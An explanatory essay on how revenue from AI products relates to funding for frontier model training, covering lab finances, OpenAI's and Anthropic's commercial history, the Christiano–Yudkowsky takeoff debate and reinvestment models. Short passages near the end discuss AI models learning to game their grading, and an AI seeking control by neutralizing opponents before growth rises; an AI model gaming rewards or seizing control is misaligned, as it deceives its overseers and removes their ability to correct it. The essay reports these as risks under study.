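# How Revenue From AI Products Shapes Funding for Frontier Scaling

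## The question, the terms and how AI labs came to sell products

Frontier AI labs train the most capable AI models, and most of them also sell products based on models they have already trained. OpenAI sells subscriptions to its chatbot, ChatGPT, and Anthropic sells access to its Claude models, which many programmers use to write code. These are *incremental products*, which a lab sells using today's AI before it reaches a long-term goal such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. *Frontier scaling* is the labs' continuing effort to train new models with much more computing power and to build or rent the data centers this needs. Its cost has grown quickly. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

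When a programmer pays $20 a month for a coding assistant, does some of that money help train the next model? Do these sales change how soon that model arrives, or how much the public knows about it beforehand?

People who answer yes can mean different things. One claim is that product revenue, the money customers pay for incremental products, pays for scaling. It can do so directly, when a lab spends it on training, or indirectly, when investors and lenders see the sales and put in their own money. The indirect route may well be the larger one, since investors can pay now for a share of many years of future sales. A second claim is that selling products makes progress gradual and visible, because customers use each model before a stronger one replaces it. A third is that product revenue speeds up progress.

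Any of these can be true without the others. If investors would have supplied the same money anyway, revenue could pay for a good deal of scaling and leave the pace unchanged. If customers' requests tie up chips and engineers that researchers wanted, products could make progress more visible and slow it down. Revenue could even speed up progress while hiding it, should a lab use its best models internally for a long time before releasing them. (The wait between a lab having a model and the public being able to use it is the *release lag*.)

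### How money moves through a lab

A small invented income statement shows the steps. The figures are for one year at an imaginary lab.

| Item | $ million |
|---|---|
| Product revenue | 100 |
| Serving compute and other direct costs of serving customers | −45 |
| **Gross profit** | **55** |
| Research compute | −90 |
| Salaries, sales and everything else | −35 |
| **Operating loss** | **−70** |
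| Outside capital needed | 70 |

Serving compute, which engineers also call inference, is the computing power that answers customers' requests. Its cost is subtracted from revenue first, because the lab cannot earn the revenue without it. The remainder is gross profit, the only part of revenue that can go towards research. Research compute covers experiments, the generation of training data, and training itself. In this example, it costs more than the whole gross profit, and the lab also has to pay staff, so it needs another $70 million in outside capital, which is money from share sales, loans, or a parent company's other businesses. A real lab's gap can be far larger. Anthropic's operating loss for 2025 was more than $8 billion, according to a report on its stock-market listing papers, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026).

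The share of the imaginary lab's research compute that customers paid for depends on which costs gross profit is assumed to cover first. If research comes first, customers paid for 55 of the 90, or 61%. If salaries and sales come first, only 20 is left for research, and customers paid for 22%. Both calculations are legitimate because the revenue isn't tied to particular costs. *Cost coverage* avoids this choice by dividing product revenue by total operating costs, here 100 by 170, or 59%.

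Comparing gross profit with only the cost of the *final training run*, the main run that produces the released model, can make a lab look self-financing when it is not. Suppose that run cost $15 million of the $90 million, with the rest spent on experiments and other work. Gross profit would cover the run more than three times over, even though the lab lost $70 million that year.

Growth doesn't necessarily close the gap either. If revenue, serving costs and research compute all triple the following year while the other costs double, cost coverage rises slightly to 63%, but the loss grows from $70 million to $175 million. Outside capital then covers a slightly smaller share of the lab's costs, but the lab needs two and a half times as much of it. Labs also sign contracts for computing capacity years ahead (*compute commitments*), so a lab may owe money for research before it knows what its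 products will earn.

Many of the revenue figures in news stories are *annualized revenue*, or run-rate revenue, which a company calculates by scaling recent revenue up to a full year, for example by multiplying the latest month by twelve. The result matches the revenue the company books over the year if sales are flat, but is much higher if sales are growing fast. A lab that sells $1 million in January and grows by 20% a month will sell about $7.4 million in December. Its annualized revenue is then $89 million, though it has booked just under $40 million over the year.

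Anthropic's figures have the same gap. Its annualized revenue was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO*, but PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026) reports that it booked nearly $4.6 billion that year. Both numbers can be correct, but only booked revenue should be compared with a year's costs. Booked revenue and the operating loss that Almazora reported imply that revenue covered a little over a third of Anthropic's costs. Using the annualized figure by mistake would give about 70%.

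### From research labs to product companies

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In March 2019 it set up OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company that could take investors' money but limited what they could earn from it. For the first round the limit was 100 times the investment, with anything beyond that going to the nonprofit. (The business has since changed form again. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, it has been a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a duty to its stated mission, since October 2025.)

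OpenAI (2019) attributed the change mainly to the cost of computing. The most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power, and the organization had decided to scale up much faster than its founders had planned. It expected to need billions of dollars for cloud computing, staff and supercomputers. The company, which then had around 100 employees, wrote that it would focus on "developing new AI technologies, not commercial products", and hoped to work out how to earn a return only after it had created safe AGI.

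Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that July. In its announcement of the deal, OpenAI (2019) acknowledged that building a product was the most obvious way to cover its costs, but rejected the idea because it "would mean changing our focus". It planned instead to license some of its technology, with Microsoft as the preferred partner for commercializing it. Microsoft also became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, so OpenAI's spending on cloud computing would go back to Microsoft. OpenAI still needed more money. In October its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that it would probably need more capital than any nonprofit had ever raised, as Fortune (2019) reported.

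OpenAI had no product when it received the first billion dollars, so product revenue cannot have attracted the money. Given the licensing plan, Microsoft may well have been paying for the prospect of revenue, but a prospect is weaker evidence for an investor than a sales record.

OpenAI dropped its reluctance about products within a year. In June 2020 it opened an application programming interface (API) that let other companies' software send text to models of the GPT-3 family and get text back. OpenAI (2020) described commercial products as one way to ensure it had enough funding to succeed. The first reason it listed for selling access instead of giving the models away was that the income would help pay for research, safety and policy work. OpenAI thus directly linked product revenue to funding for its work, but only as a statement of intent, and it gave no amounts.

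The decision also changed how openly OpenAI released new models. It had released the previous model, GPT-2, in stages, until anyone could download the full weights, the learned numbers needed to run a model. It released GPT-3 through the API, as it recounted in a later comment to a US government agency. Its reasons were partly financial, but it also argued that few smaller businesses could afford to run models of that size themselves, and that it could cut off a customer who misused an API but could not take back a downloaded model. The API let ordinary businesses use a model they could never have run themselves, but outsiders could not download a copy to examine.

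The API was in demand from the start, with tens of thousands of applications for access by September 2020, according to OpenAI (2020). By then, OpenAI was also licensing GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products.

GitHub Copilot is a coding assistant that suggests code as the user types. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, launched a test version in June 2021 (SiliconANGLE, *GitHub’s AI-powered developer assistant Copilot is now available to all programmers*, 2022). A year later, GitHub (2022) began selling it to individuals for $10 a month or $100 a year, with free use for verified students and the maintainers of popular open-source projects. Copilot used OpenAI's technology, but subscribers paid GitHub, so OpenAI could receive some of that money only if Microsoft passed it on as license fees or new investment. The same subscription payment might therefore appear in OpenAI's accounts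 as revenue, as outside capital, or not at all.

OpenAI released ChatGPT for free on November 30, 2022. In the launch post, OpenAI (2022) said it wanted to get users' feedback and learn about the model's strengths and weaknesses. The staff seem not to have expected a hit. In an account that Willison (2023) quotes, some of them bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT had a million users within five days.

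Altman had warned that ChatGPT could not stay free for everyone, and OpenAI soon introduced a paid plan. In January 2023, Fortune (2023) reported a price of $42 a month, but the plan OpenAI launched on February 1 cost $20. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing ChatGPT Plus* (2023) that subscriptions would help it support free access for as many people as possible, which is a different use for the money from the one it had given for the API. A fee that covers free users' requests pays for serving compute and does not directly fund training. Free users may still help in other ways, since their feedback can improve the next model and their numbers can impress investors.

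Nine days before the subscription launched, OpenAI (2023) announced a multi-year investment from Microsoft worth several billion dollars, following earlier ones in 2019 and 2021. ChatGPT then had an enormous audience and hardly any subscription income. The audience may not have prompted the investment, because ChatGPT had been out for less than eight weeks and deals of that size usually take months to negotiate, so talks may have been well under way before its release. Microsoft's cloud was to run all of OpenAI's research, API and products, which also helps explain why outsiders struggle to separate research compute from serving compute.

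Anthropic went through a similar change, even though, according to Fortune, its founders had left OpenAI partly because they thought it put too much emphasis on commercial products. Anthropic raised $124 million in 2021 and $580 million in 2022. It described the second round as money for "large-scale experimental infrastructure" to study and improve the safety of large models. In February 2023, *Google is investing $300M in an OpenAI challenger* (Mollman, 2023) reported that Google had invested $300 million for a stake of roughly 10%. These investments total about $1 billion, all made before Claude was on general sale.

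By April 2023, Anthropic planned to raise as much as $5 billion over two years, take on OpenAI and enter more than a dozen major industries, according to company documents that TechCrunch had seen and VentureBeat discussed. It told investors that the models it meant to build could begin to automate large parts of the economy. When it raised another $450 million in May, Anthropic listed expanding its products first among its plans for the money, ahead of further safety research.

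Both labs, then, raised large sums of outside capital before they had significant product revenue. This counts against the idea that customers paid for the early scaling, and it suggests that a lab could raise a billion dollars on promise alone. It is much weaker evidence about recent years, because a lab with large sales may be funded differently from one with nothing to sell. Anthropic booked $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026).

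### What the evidence can settle

The main difficulty is that revenue, investment and capability have all risen together since 2023, and each plausibly feeds the others. A better model sells more, higher sales attract investors, and their money buys the computing power for a better model. But all three would also have risen together if investors who believed in AGI had been willing to fund everything regardless of sales. Company accounts can show what share of costs customers cover, but not what a lab would have done without them. Estimates of computing use can show whether serving customers takes capacity away from research. Loan and investment contracts give better evidence of cause, at least where lenders tie their money to expected sales. Comparing labs that earn a lot with labs that earn little is the closest available substitute for an experiment, but a poor one because the labs differ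 in so many other ways. Release dates and test scores can show how gradual progress has been and how intensely rivals have competed, but not why. Theoretical arguments and economic models show what would follow from particular assumptions, so their conclusions are only as reliable as the evidence for those assumptions.

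## The argument that useful products make AI progress gradual

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, made an influential argument that useful products make AI progress more gradual. OpenAI would not have a product to sell for more than two years. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from modest economic importance to far exceeding human ability. Christiano thought a continuous acceleration was more likely than the takeoff some researchers expected, which would begin with a breakthrough inside a small group and give others little warning. He reasoned that slightly weaker and already useful systems would precede each stronger one.

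### Christiano's argument

Christiano's argument starts from the premise that weaker systems are already valuable. Making a slightly worse version of something is usually easier than making the thing itself. If a lab can build an AI that transforms the economy in 2035, some lab could probably build one nearly as good in 2034. He expected the earlier system to bring growth almost as fast.

Christiano then assumed that people who want this value will pay to get it early. If someone can raise the money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier somebody else could have raised half as much, trained a weaker AI that would still transform the world, and collected six months of enormous profits. He thought this would almost certainly have been worth doing, so somebody probably would have done it.

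Heavy investment, in turn, uses up the easy gains. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, looks like a counterexample to gradual progress because it was far better than earlier Go programs. In a 2021 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime proponent of sudden takeoff, Christiano said such leaps happen when a large lab enters a field where lone programmers had set the records. Little money had gone into computer Go, so a rich newcomer could find big improvements quickly. He thought finding them would be much harder in an industry that had already spent trillions of dollars looking. If all of this holds, each powerful system follows a slightly worse one that people are already paying to use.

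Product revenue matters in Christiano's argument mainly because it shows investors where the value is. Customers don't have to pay for the research themselves. When Yudkowsky asked whether the trillions would come from current profits or from the hope of future ones, Christiano answered that it would mostly be hope, with soaring company valuations financing much of the spending, though he thought revenue would probably be in the trillions too.

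Christiano also applied the argument to coding assistants. He expected bad ones, then slightly less bad ones. He guessed that Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, would quickly reach revenue of less than $10 million a year, which would then double annually. At that rate, it would earn at most about $320 million in 2026. Anthropic booked about fifty times that in the first half of 2026, though it sells much more than coding help. Revenue did start small and grow, but much faster than he guessed.

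### The doubling test

Christiano expressed his view as a prediction that world output will double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. World output now takes about 25 years to double, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the debate. That is growth of just under 3% a year. Doubling in four years takes about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. If he is right, the world economy will spend several years growing at an intermediate speed instead of going almost directly from ordinary to explosive growth.

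Christiano's prediction requires the four-year doubling of output to end before the one-year doubling begins. Without this condition, the prediction would come true almost automatically, because output also at least doubles over any four-year period that contains a one-year doubling, assuming it doesn't shrink in the other three years. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

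Christiano called his view "slow takeoff", a confusing name for what is better described as *gradual takeoff*. He wrote in *Arguments about fast takeoff* that the disagreement is mostly about what happens before anyone builds powerful AGI, and that he expects weaker systems to have radically transformed the world by then. If two charts of AI's economic impact reach AGI on the same date, the "slow" curve starts rising earlier and shows more impact at every point before then. Yudkowsky complained that people who expect slow takeoff usually also expect AGI later, so on their view the big effects may well be further from today. That is a fair point about calendar dates, but Christiano means only that the effects come earlier relative to AGI.

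### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky doubted that investors would find the valuable path in time. Christiano's argument depends on many well-funded competitors knowing roughly which research leads to AGI and funding it as soon as it is profitable. Markets often miss such opportunities. No mRNA vaccine factories were ready when COVID-19 arrived, though they would have been enormously valuable. Companies had spent billions on better software before AlphaGo, but no comparable team with as much computing power as AlphaGo's was trying to build a similar system. Yudkowsky thought somebody might spend $1 billion on the crucial approach to AGI before anyone else had spent $100 million on it. He accepted that AGI could come from a crowded, steadily improving industry, as better computer chips do, but he thought this was unusual in the history of technology.

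Christiano replied that individual projects make surprising leaps all the time, but the leading projects rarely do because they have already made the easy improvements. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total research spending jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. AI has since become about as crowded and well-funded an industry as his argument could require. This makes it less likely that an important approach has been neglected, though investors could still be crowding into the wrong one.

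Yudkowsky then disputed the premise that weaker systems are valuable in practice. He pointed out that researchers can already design a vaccine in a day and spend the rest of the time on trials and approval, so an AI that designs one in an hour adds little. Regulation also holds back housing, aircraft and medicine. He thought AI might destroy the world before the average person could buy a self-driving car, even if the technology for the car already existed. Labs would then have impressive prototypes while the economy changed little. He also expected the prototypes to be much more advanced than anything on sale, which would mean a long delay before release.

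Christiano answered that factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and the equipment in data centers could all be improved, and that the whole world was unlikely to refuse to build them. He argued that AI didn't have to reach everyone, since a few technology companies could grow to 10 or 20% of the US economy. Events have favored Christiano on revenue. Labs could sell chatbots and coding assistants without waiting years for a regulator's approval, and Yudkowsky himself had named coding as a relatively unregulated market where income might grow quickly. Events have not favored Christiano in the same way on world output, because most of the economy consists of industries that adopt new tools more slowly than programmers do.

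The hardest objection to answer is that AI may reach a key threshold late in its development. In a nuclear reactor, the reaction dies out if each splitting atom triggers an average of 0.999 further splits, but grows without limit if the average is 1.001, even though the two reactor designs are nearly identical. Yudkowsky thought intelligence had a similar threshold and cited human evolution as evidence. Chimpanzee brains are built much like human ones, but only humans have developed anything like a space program.

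Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, so large and easy improvements in those abilities could go unused for millions of years. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares this to a company that designs brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it sets one up, sales jump from almost zero to millions of units. AI companies, by contrast, want useful systems and would not leave such a large and easy improvement unused for long. If general reasoning is very helpful, they will build it in as early as they can, while it is still weak. Yudkowsky granted that this might change the shape of the curve, but argued that the human case still shows that a small design change can unlock a very wide range of abilities. He saw no reason why such a change should arrive years before a dangerous system.

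They disagreed about AI that improves AI for much the same reason. Christiano argued that before any system is great at improving AI, there will be one that is mediocre at it. Yudkowsky agreed, but said that the gap between the two might last a month or an hour. AI in 2026 looks like the mediocre stage. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, and that several teams had stopped holding office hours for technical problems because AI agents now dealt with many of them. Yet a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. This is good evidence that the mediocre stage exists, but not about how long it will last, which is what Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about.

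### What revenue can show about takeoff

In 2023 Christiano proposed treating AI revenue as evidence about whether takeoff will be gradual or sudden. Suppose that, if takeoff is sudden, AI's annual revenue just before it is equally likely to fall in any of the six tenfold steps between $10 million and $10 trillion. Reaching $1 billion without a takeoff rules out two of the six steps, which had a third of the probability. If takeoff is gradual, revenue was expected to get this far, so the odds of gradual takeoff improve by a factor of 3/2. At $100 billion the factor is 3. Anthropic's annualized revenue alone passed $65 billion in 2026, which would put the factor at about 2.7 and raise the probability of gradual takeoff from 50% to 73% for someone who started at even odds.

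Steven Byrnes, a researcher who expects AGI to need different methods from today's language models, objected that he had never made the prediction Christiano was testing. A theory about a future kind of AI need not imply anything about how much the present kind will earn. He also argued that anyone could have foreseen AI earning over $1 billion, since translation alone is an industry of about $60 billion a year. The distinctive prediction of the gradual view is that AI will earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive, and revenue is still nowhere near that. Byrnes seems right that the first few tenfold increases in revenue are weaker evidence than Christiano's equal probabilities imply. Still, each further increase makes it harder to maintain that AI will have only a modest effect on the economy until explosive growth begins.

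### Losing control before growth rises

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, thought both sides were paying too much attention to world output. People who worry about AI should care about what he called the point of no return, the last date on which they can still change the outcome, which could come years before growth picks up. An AI that seeks control only has to neutralize its opponents, while growth has to wait for businesses to adopt the technology. Growth may even slow at first while businesses pay to reorganize, as economists have argued about the steam engine, the electric dynamo and the computer.

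Kokotajlo cited European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the world's oceans. World output was still roughly on its old trend and did not grow much faster until around 1850. He did not rely heavily on the analogy, but it shows that a lasting shift in power can come long before a rise in growth.

The economic record fits Christiano's pattern better. Kokotajlo also searched it for a doubling of world output that did not follow an earlier doubling over a period four times as long. One near miss was the 300 years after 1300, when output doubled although it had not done so in the previous 1,200 years. But output had doubled in the 1,200 years ending in 1200, and it had fallen between 1100 and 1300, so the later growth was partly a recovery.

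Kokotajlo proposed judging a takeoff by other things, such as whether smaller accidents give a warning first, how aware people are of the risks, and how many groups have comparable power. Christiano still expected growth to come first, because AI companies can release products much faster than older industries and so would have time to sell each system before the next one replaced it. Product revenue shows change sooner than world output does, because it appears as soon as customers pay, but it cannot show a loss of control.

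### The overhang argument

Christiano also drew on his view of gradual progress to argue about what researchers should do. He argued that if labs hold back from making AI useful, they let an *overhang* build up. An overhang is unused potential, such as idle chips or untried methods, that leads to a sudden jump when someone later exploits it all at once.

Christiano (2023) made this case in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a defense of his own work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Critics said that RLHF had made AI more profitable and so hastened dangerous systems. He replied that without it people would have underestimated AI for longer, so progress would have been slower for a while and then more abrupt once they noticed their mistake. He argued that slowing down scaling has a similar effect, since spending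 later rises faster from a lower starting point. He preferred a world where training a transformative AI costs $10 billion to one where it costs $1 billion, because a lab that has just spent $1 billion might find ten times as much for its next attempt, but few could follow a $10 billion run with a $100 billion one.

Christiano suggested that making AI look a year more advanced today might bring powerful AI forward by only half a year, because training people, building products and raising money all take time. The world would lose a year now but gain half a year later, close to the arrival of dangerous systems, when safety research is more useful. If later years are worth twice as much as present ones, the two effects cancel out. He still thought that faster progress had probably become harmful on balance around the time of GPT-3, and that overhangs reduced the harm without removing it.

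OpenAI built its release policy around gradual change. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), written by Altman, said the company wanted to deploy successively more powerful systems and learn from their use, to avoid having only "one shot to get it right". It added that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and introduce regulation. In *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, two outsiders tried to reconstruct Altman's reasoning. Their best guess was that he thinks powerful AI should come soon but in small steps, a view neither fully accepted.

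A company that sells AI models has an obvious interest in believing this argument. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* made the same observation about a later statement of the policy. That interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but the argument only supports releasing each model soon after training it. It doesn't support training the next model as fast as possible, because a lab could release every model promptly while scaling slowly.

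The AI safety company Conjecture rejected the overhang argument outright. Its *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues that advancing capabilities has much larger downsides than it appears to, and that a merely plausible argument is not enough to justify it. In a later exchange with Christiano, Conjecture added that the field's focus on ever larger language models was partly an accident of history. If GPT-2 and GPT-3 had not drawn so much attention to scaling, it said, researchers might have taken a different path, and nobody would have had to catch up on scaling. There is also a little evidence against the idea that fast progress now means slower progress later. The research group AI Impacts looked at past advances in AI and other technologies and found no sign that a large advance slowed progress afterwards, though it described the work as very preliminary.

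Oliver Habryka, replying to Christiano, estimated that ChatGPT's success advanced AI capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of research investment, because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. Christiano thought people would have discovered how good the models were anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out a few months later. If he is right, ChatGPT mostly made the investment happen slightly sooner.

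### The same capability with and without products

An invented example shows what the overhang argument depends on. Suppose a capability needs a $10 billion training run, and the largest run so far cost $10 million. In one world, labs sell products for ten years and the cost of their largest run doubles every year, reaching $10 billion in year 10. In another world, nobody sells AI products for ten years and the largest run stays at $10 million. Then investors notice what AI could do, and spending starts to rise. The example makes the big simplification that the capability needs the same $10 billion run in both worlds.

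Safety researchers can study systems fairly close to the final one during the years of the last hundredfold increase in spending, from $100 million to $10 billion. Each of those years counts twice in the right-hand column, as in Christiano's break-even calculation.

| World | Capability arrives | Length of the last hundredfold increase | Years to prepare, counting late years twice |
|---|---|---|---|
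| Products for ten years, spending doubles yearly | Year 10 | 6.6 years | 16.6 |
| No products, then spending rises tenfold a year | Year 13 | 2.0 years | 15.0 |
| No products, then spending rises fourfold a year | Year 15 | 3.3 years | 18.3 |
| No products, then spending doubles yearly | Year 20 | 6.6 years | 26.6 |

The world with products gets more useful time to prepare than the world without them only if the latecomers can increase their spending more than about 5.7-fold a year. If chip factories or cautious investors limit them to doubling it each year, the world without products gets an equally gradual takeoff and ten more years before it. Anthropic's spending on computing grew a little more than fourfold a year between 2023 and the third quarter of 2026, helped by large sales. At that rate, the world without products gets more useful time. But this result depends heavily on how the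 late years are weighted. Counting them three times instead of twice lowers the threshold to about 3.4-fold, so the world with products does better at Anthropic's rate.

The table also omits the chips that labs use to serve customers. By year 10, the labs with products can buy enough computing power for a $10 billion run, and they have more computing power serving customers. If someone then finds a method that is ten times as efficient, these labs can immediately train the equivalent of a $100 billion model. In the world without products, the same discovery in year 10 gives the equivalent of a $100 million model. Ten years of sales have therefore used up the spending overhang but created a chip overhang. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* describes a related effect, in which early investment speeds up the eventual takeoff because labs can run more AI researchers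 when it starts.

### Why gradual progress need not be slow or safe

A takeoff can pass through every intermediate stage and still be fast. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this kind of takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson, whose economic model prompted the comparison, gave even odds that AI would go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them in under three years.

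Christiano does not find gradual progress reassuring. In November 2026 he said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, Forbes Australia reported. World output has almost no chance of passing his 2018 test by then. A four-year doubling that ends in late 2029 would have to start in late 2025. After a first year of ordinary growth, the world economy would need to grow by about 25% in each of the remaining three years. A takeover on that schedule would come before the growth his test requires, as Kokotajlo had warned it could.

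It could also come after millions of people had spent years paying to use slightly weaker systems. Christiano worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. This habit can carry over from each model to the next, even if the improvements between them are small.

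## Economic models of reinvested revenue

Christiano expected most AI spending to be financed in the hope of future profits. How much a lab must raise from investors depends on how fast its gross profit grows compared with its research spending.

### The reinvestment loop

In any year, a lab's budget for research has two sources:

research spending = reinvested gross profit + outside capital

Research produces better models, and the gross profit from those models helps pay for the next round of research. Suppose a lab starts by spending 10 units on research and triples its spending every year. It reinvests all of its gross profit, which starts at 5 units. The table compares the outside funding the lab needs if its gross profit quadruples every year with what it needs if its gross profit only doubles.

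| Year | Research spending | Gross profit (quadrupling) | Gap | Gross profit (doubling) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 90 | 80 | 10 | 20 | 70 |
| 3 | 270 | 320 | surplus of 50 | 40 | 230 |

If gross profit quadruples each year, the lab needs 25 in total from outsiders and can then cover its own costs. If gross profit only doubles each year, the lab needs 325 over the same period and another 730 the year after. A much smaller drop in growth, from fourfold to 3.5-fold a year, would still turn the year 3 surplus of 50 into a gap of 56.

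The loop is self-financing when each dollar of research brings in enough gross profit the next year to cover that year's research. A lab that triples its research spending each year needs three dollars back, while a lab that holds its spending constant needs one. In the quadrupling case, a dollar of research is followed by $2.00 of gross profit in year 1, $2.67 in year 2 and $3.56 in year 3, the first year above the three-dollar threshold. In the doubling case, the figures are $1.00, $0.67 and $0.44.

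A good profit margin is therefore not enough to fund research when a lab's computing power grows quickly. A reader commenting on *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters* described a lab with a 50% gross margin. If its computing power stays constant, the lab can use half to serve customers and earn enough to pay for using the other half for research. But suppose its computing power triples every year, and it wants as much for research now as it will use to serve customers next year. If half of next year's computing power serves customers, the lab would need one and a half times its current total for research alone.

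The percentage version of the condition, which doesn't require a fixed growth rate, multiplies the percentage rise in capability from 1% more training compute by the percentage rise in revenue from 1% more capability. If the result is above 1, reinvested revenue alone makes growth accelerate. If it is below 1, growth fades unless something else adds to it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) derived this rule in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* as part of a larger model, in which the income can be a whole country's output or one AI company's revenue. They consider it self-evident that the company version is already under way, provided the company can buy more chips without raising their price much.

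The example unrealistically treats the growth of spending as fixed. Real labs raise their spending plans when sales go well. If the lab whose sales quadruple each year also quadruples its research spending, its gaps become 5, 20, 80 and 320, and by year 3 it needs more outside money than the lab with slow sales.

Outside funders also respond to growth. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's data center plans, much of it arranged in early 2026, before the company's revenue rose sharply. Lenders were evidently willing to act on expected sales. But the doubling lab needs thirteen times as much outside capital as the quadrupling one and has a much worse record to show funders. The supply of capital may also be limited. *How the AI labs make profit maybe eventually* suggests that OpenAI or Anthropic could perhaps raise $250–500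 billion in one more round, but probably not $1 trillion. If each unit in the table is $1 billion, such a round would get the doubling lab through year 3, but the lab would run out of money in year 4.

Recent growth looks more like the quadrupling case. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) puts 2025 research compute at $8.3 billion for OpenAI, about twice its 2024 figure, and $4.1 billion for Anthropic, about 2.7 times its 2024 figure. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the two labs' combined annualized revenue grew more than fourfold during 2025 and another 3.5-fold by August 2026, to $105 billion. Gross profit could have grown faster or slower than revenue.

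It is also unclear how much of the revenue growth came from research. You and Bye distinguish progress (better models) from diffusion (more people adopting existing models). They expect that revenue would keep growing for a while even if progress stopped. Comparing revenue growth with research growth therefore probably overstates how much revenue the latest research has generated, at least while adoption is still growing.

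*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that exponential growth in computing power can last only if revenue grows fast enough to justify it, and that so far it has. If revenue disappoints, companies might cut their investment sharply, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Training compute has been growing about fivefold a year, and without that growth, further gains would depend more on better algorithms.

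### Davidson's compute-centric framework

Davidson's framework, which he set out in full in the *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), covers worldwide investment in AI. He assumed growth rates for that investment rather than deriving it from AI product revenue, and asked how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them. He weighted each task by what people earned for doing it in 2020, and counted AI as able to do a task if a business could profitably use it for that task within a year.

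The central quantity is effective compute, which is the product of the money spent on a training run, the computation each dollar buys, and the efficiency of the algorithms. Davidson's median guess was that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take 10<sup>36</sup> operations. He thought AI able to do 20% of tasks would need about 10,000 times less effective compute, but would not have been surprised by a factor as low as 10 or as high as 100 million.

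In Davidson's framework, investment responds to partial automation through a "wake up", when companies and governments realize what AI could be worth and start spending as fast as the world can make chips. Until then, spending on AI grows at roughly its existing pace. He reasoned that automating 20% of tasks would let workers concentrate on the remaining 80%, which would raise world output by about 25%, or $20 trillion a year. When he wrote, the market for AI chips was about $20 billion. He thought investors would wake up at the latest when AI was producing trillions of dollars, but that impressive demonstrations would probably persuade them much earlier. Product revenue can help convince them, but in this framework they can wake up without it.

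Davidson assumed that after the wake-up, the world's stock of chips would grow 22% a year. He based this loosely on the growth of the chipmaker TSMC, wartime munitions production and the time it takes to build a chip factory. The share of those chips used in the largest training run would grow 75% a year until it reached a limit of about a tenth. Better hardware would add roughly 25% a year at first, and better algorithms 31%.

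These rates compound continuously, so they add up to 153%, which means effective compute grows about 4.6-fold a year. Once the share of chips reaches its limit, the total falls to 78%, or about 2.2-fold a year. At these rates, crossing a 10,000-fold gap takes six years if the share can still grow a hundredfold, and nine if it can grow only tenfold.

The other feedback is AI's own contribution to AI research. Davidson guessed that AI able to do 20% of tasks in the economy would speed up this research by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8, and that the effect would then grow. In his simulations, this shortened the crossing by a factor of about 2.5, which would reduce six to nine years to roughly two and a half to three and a half. His central estimate was three years, with about a 25% chance of less than one year and a 20% chance of more than ten.

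Davidson's central scenario put the wake-up in about 2034, but investment took off a decade earlier. ChatGPT's release set off a boom in which Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023, and by 2026 spending on AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). You and Bye cite an estimate that the whole generative AI market was earning just under $200 billion a year. So investors committed enormous sums long before AI was producing trillions, as Davidson expected. This doesn't show that they would have done so without sales, because ChatGPT was both a demonstration and, within weeks, a paid product.

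The 22% growth rate also looks low. The largest cloud companies' capital spending has been growing at about 70% a year, or 53% on Davidson's continuous measure, and he wrote that anything above 40% would surprise him. The comparison is not quite fair to him because his figure covers all chips and excludes price increases, whereas AI companies have been able to outbid other buyers for existing production.

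### GATE's planner

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) makes investment a choice instead of an assumed rate. It links three models. In the first, investment in chips and research produces effective compute. In the second, effective compute determines what share of the world's work AI can do and how many "digital workers" can do it. In the third, human and digital workers produce the world's output, part of which goes back into AI.

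*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) explains that growth can be very fast when output is reinvested to make more AI workers, which then produce more output. Reinvestment cannot expand the human workforce in the same way.

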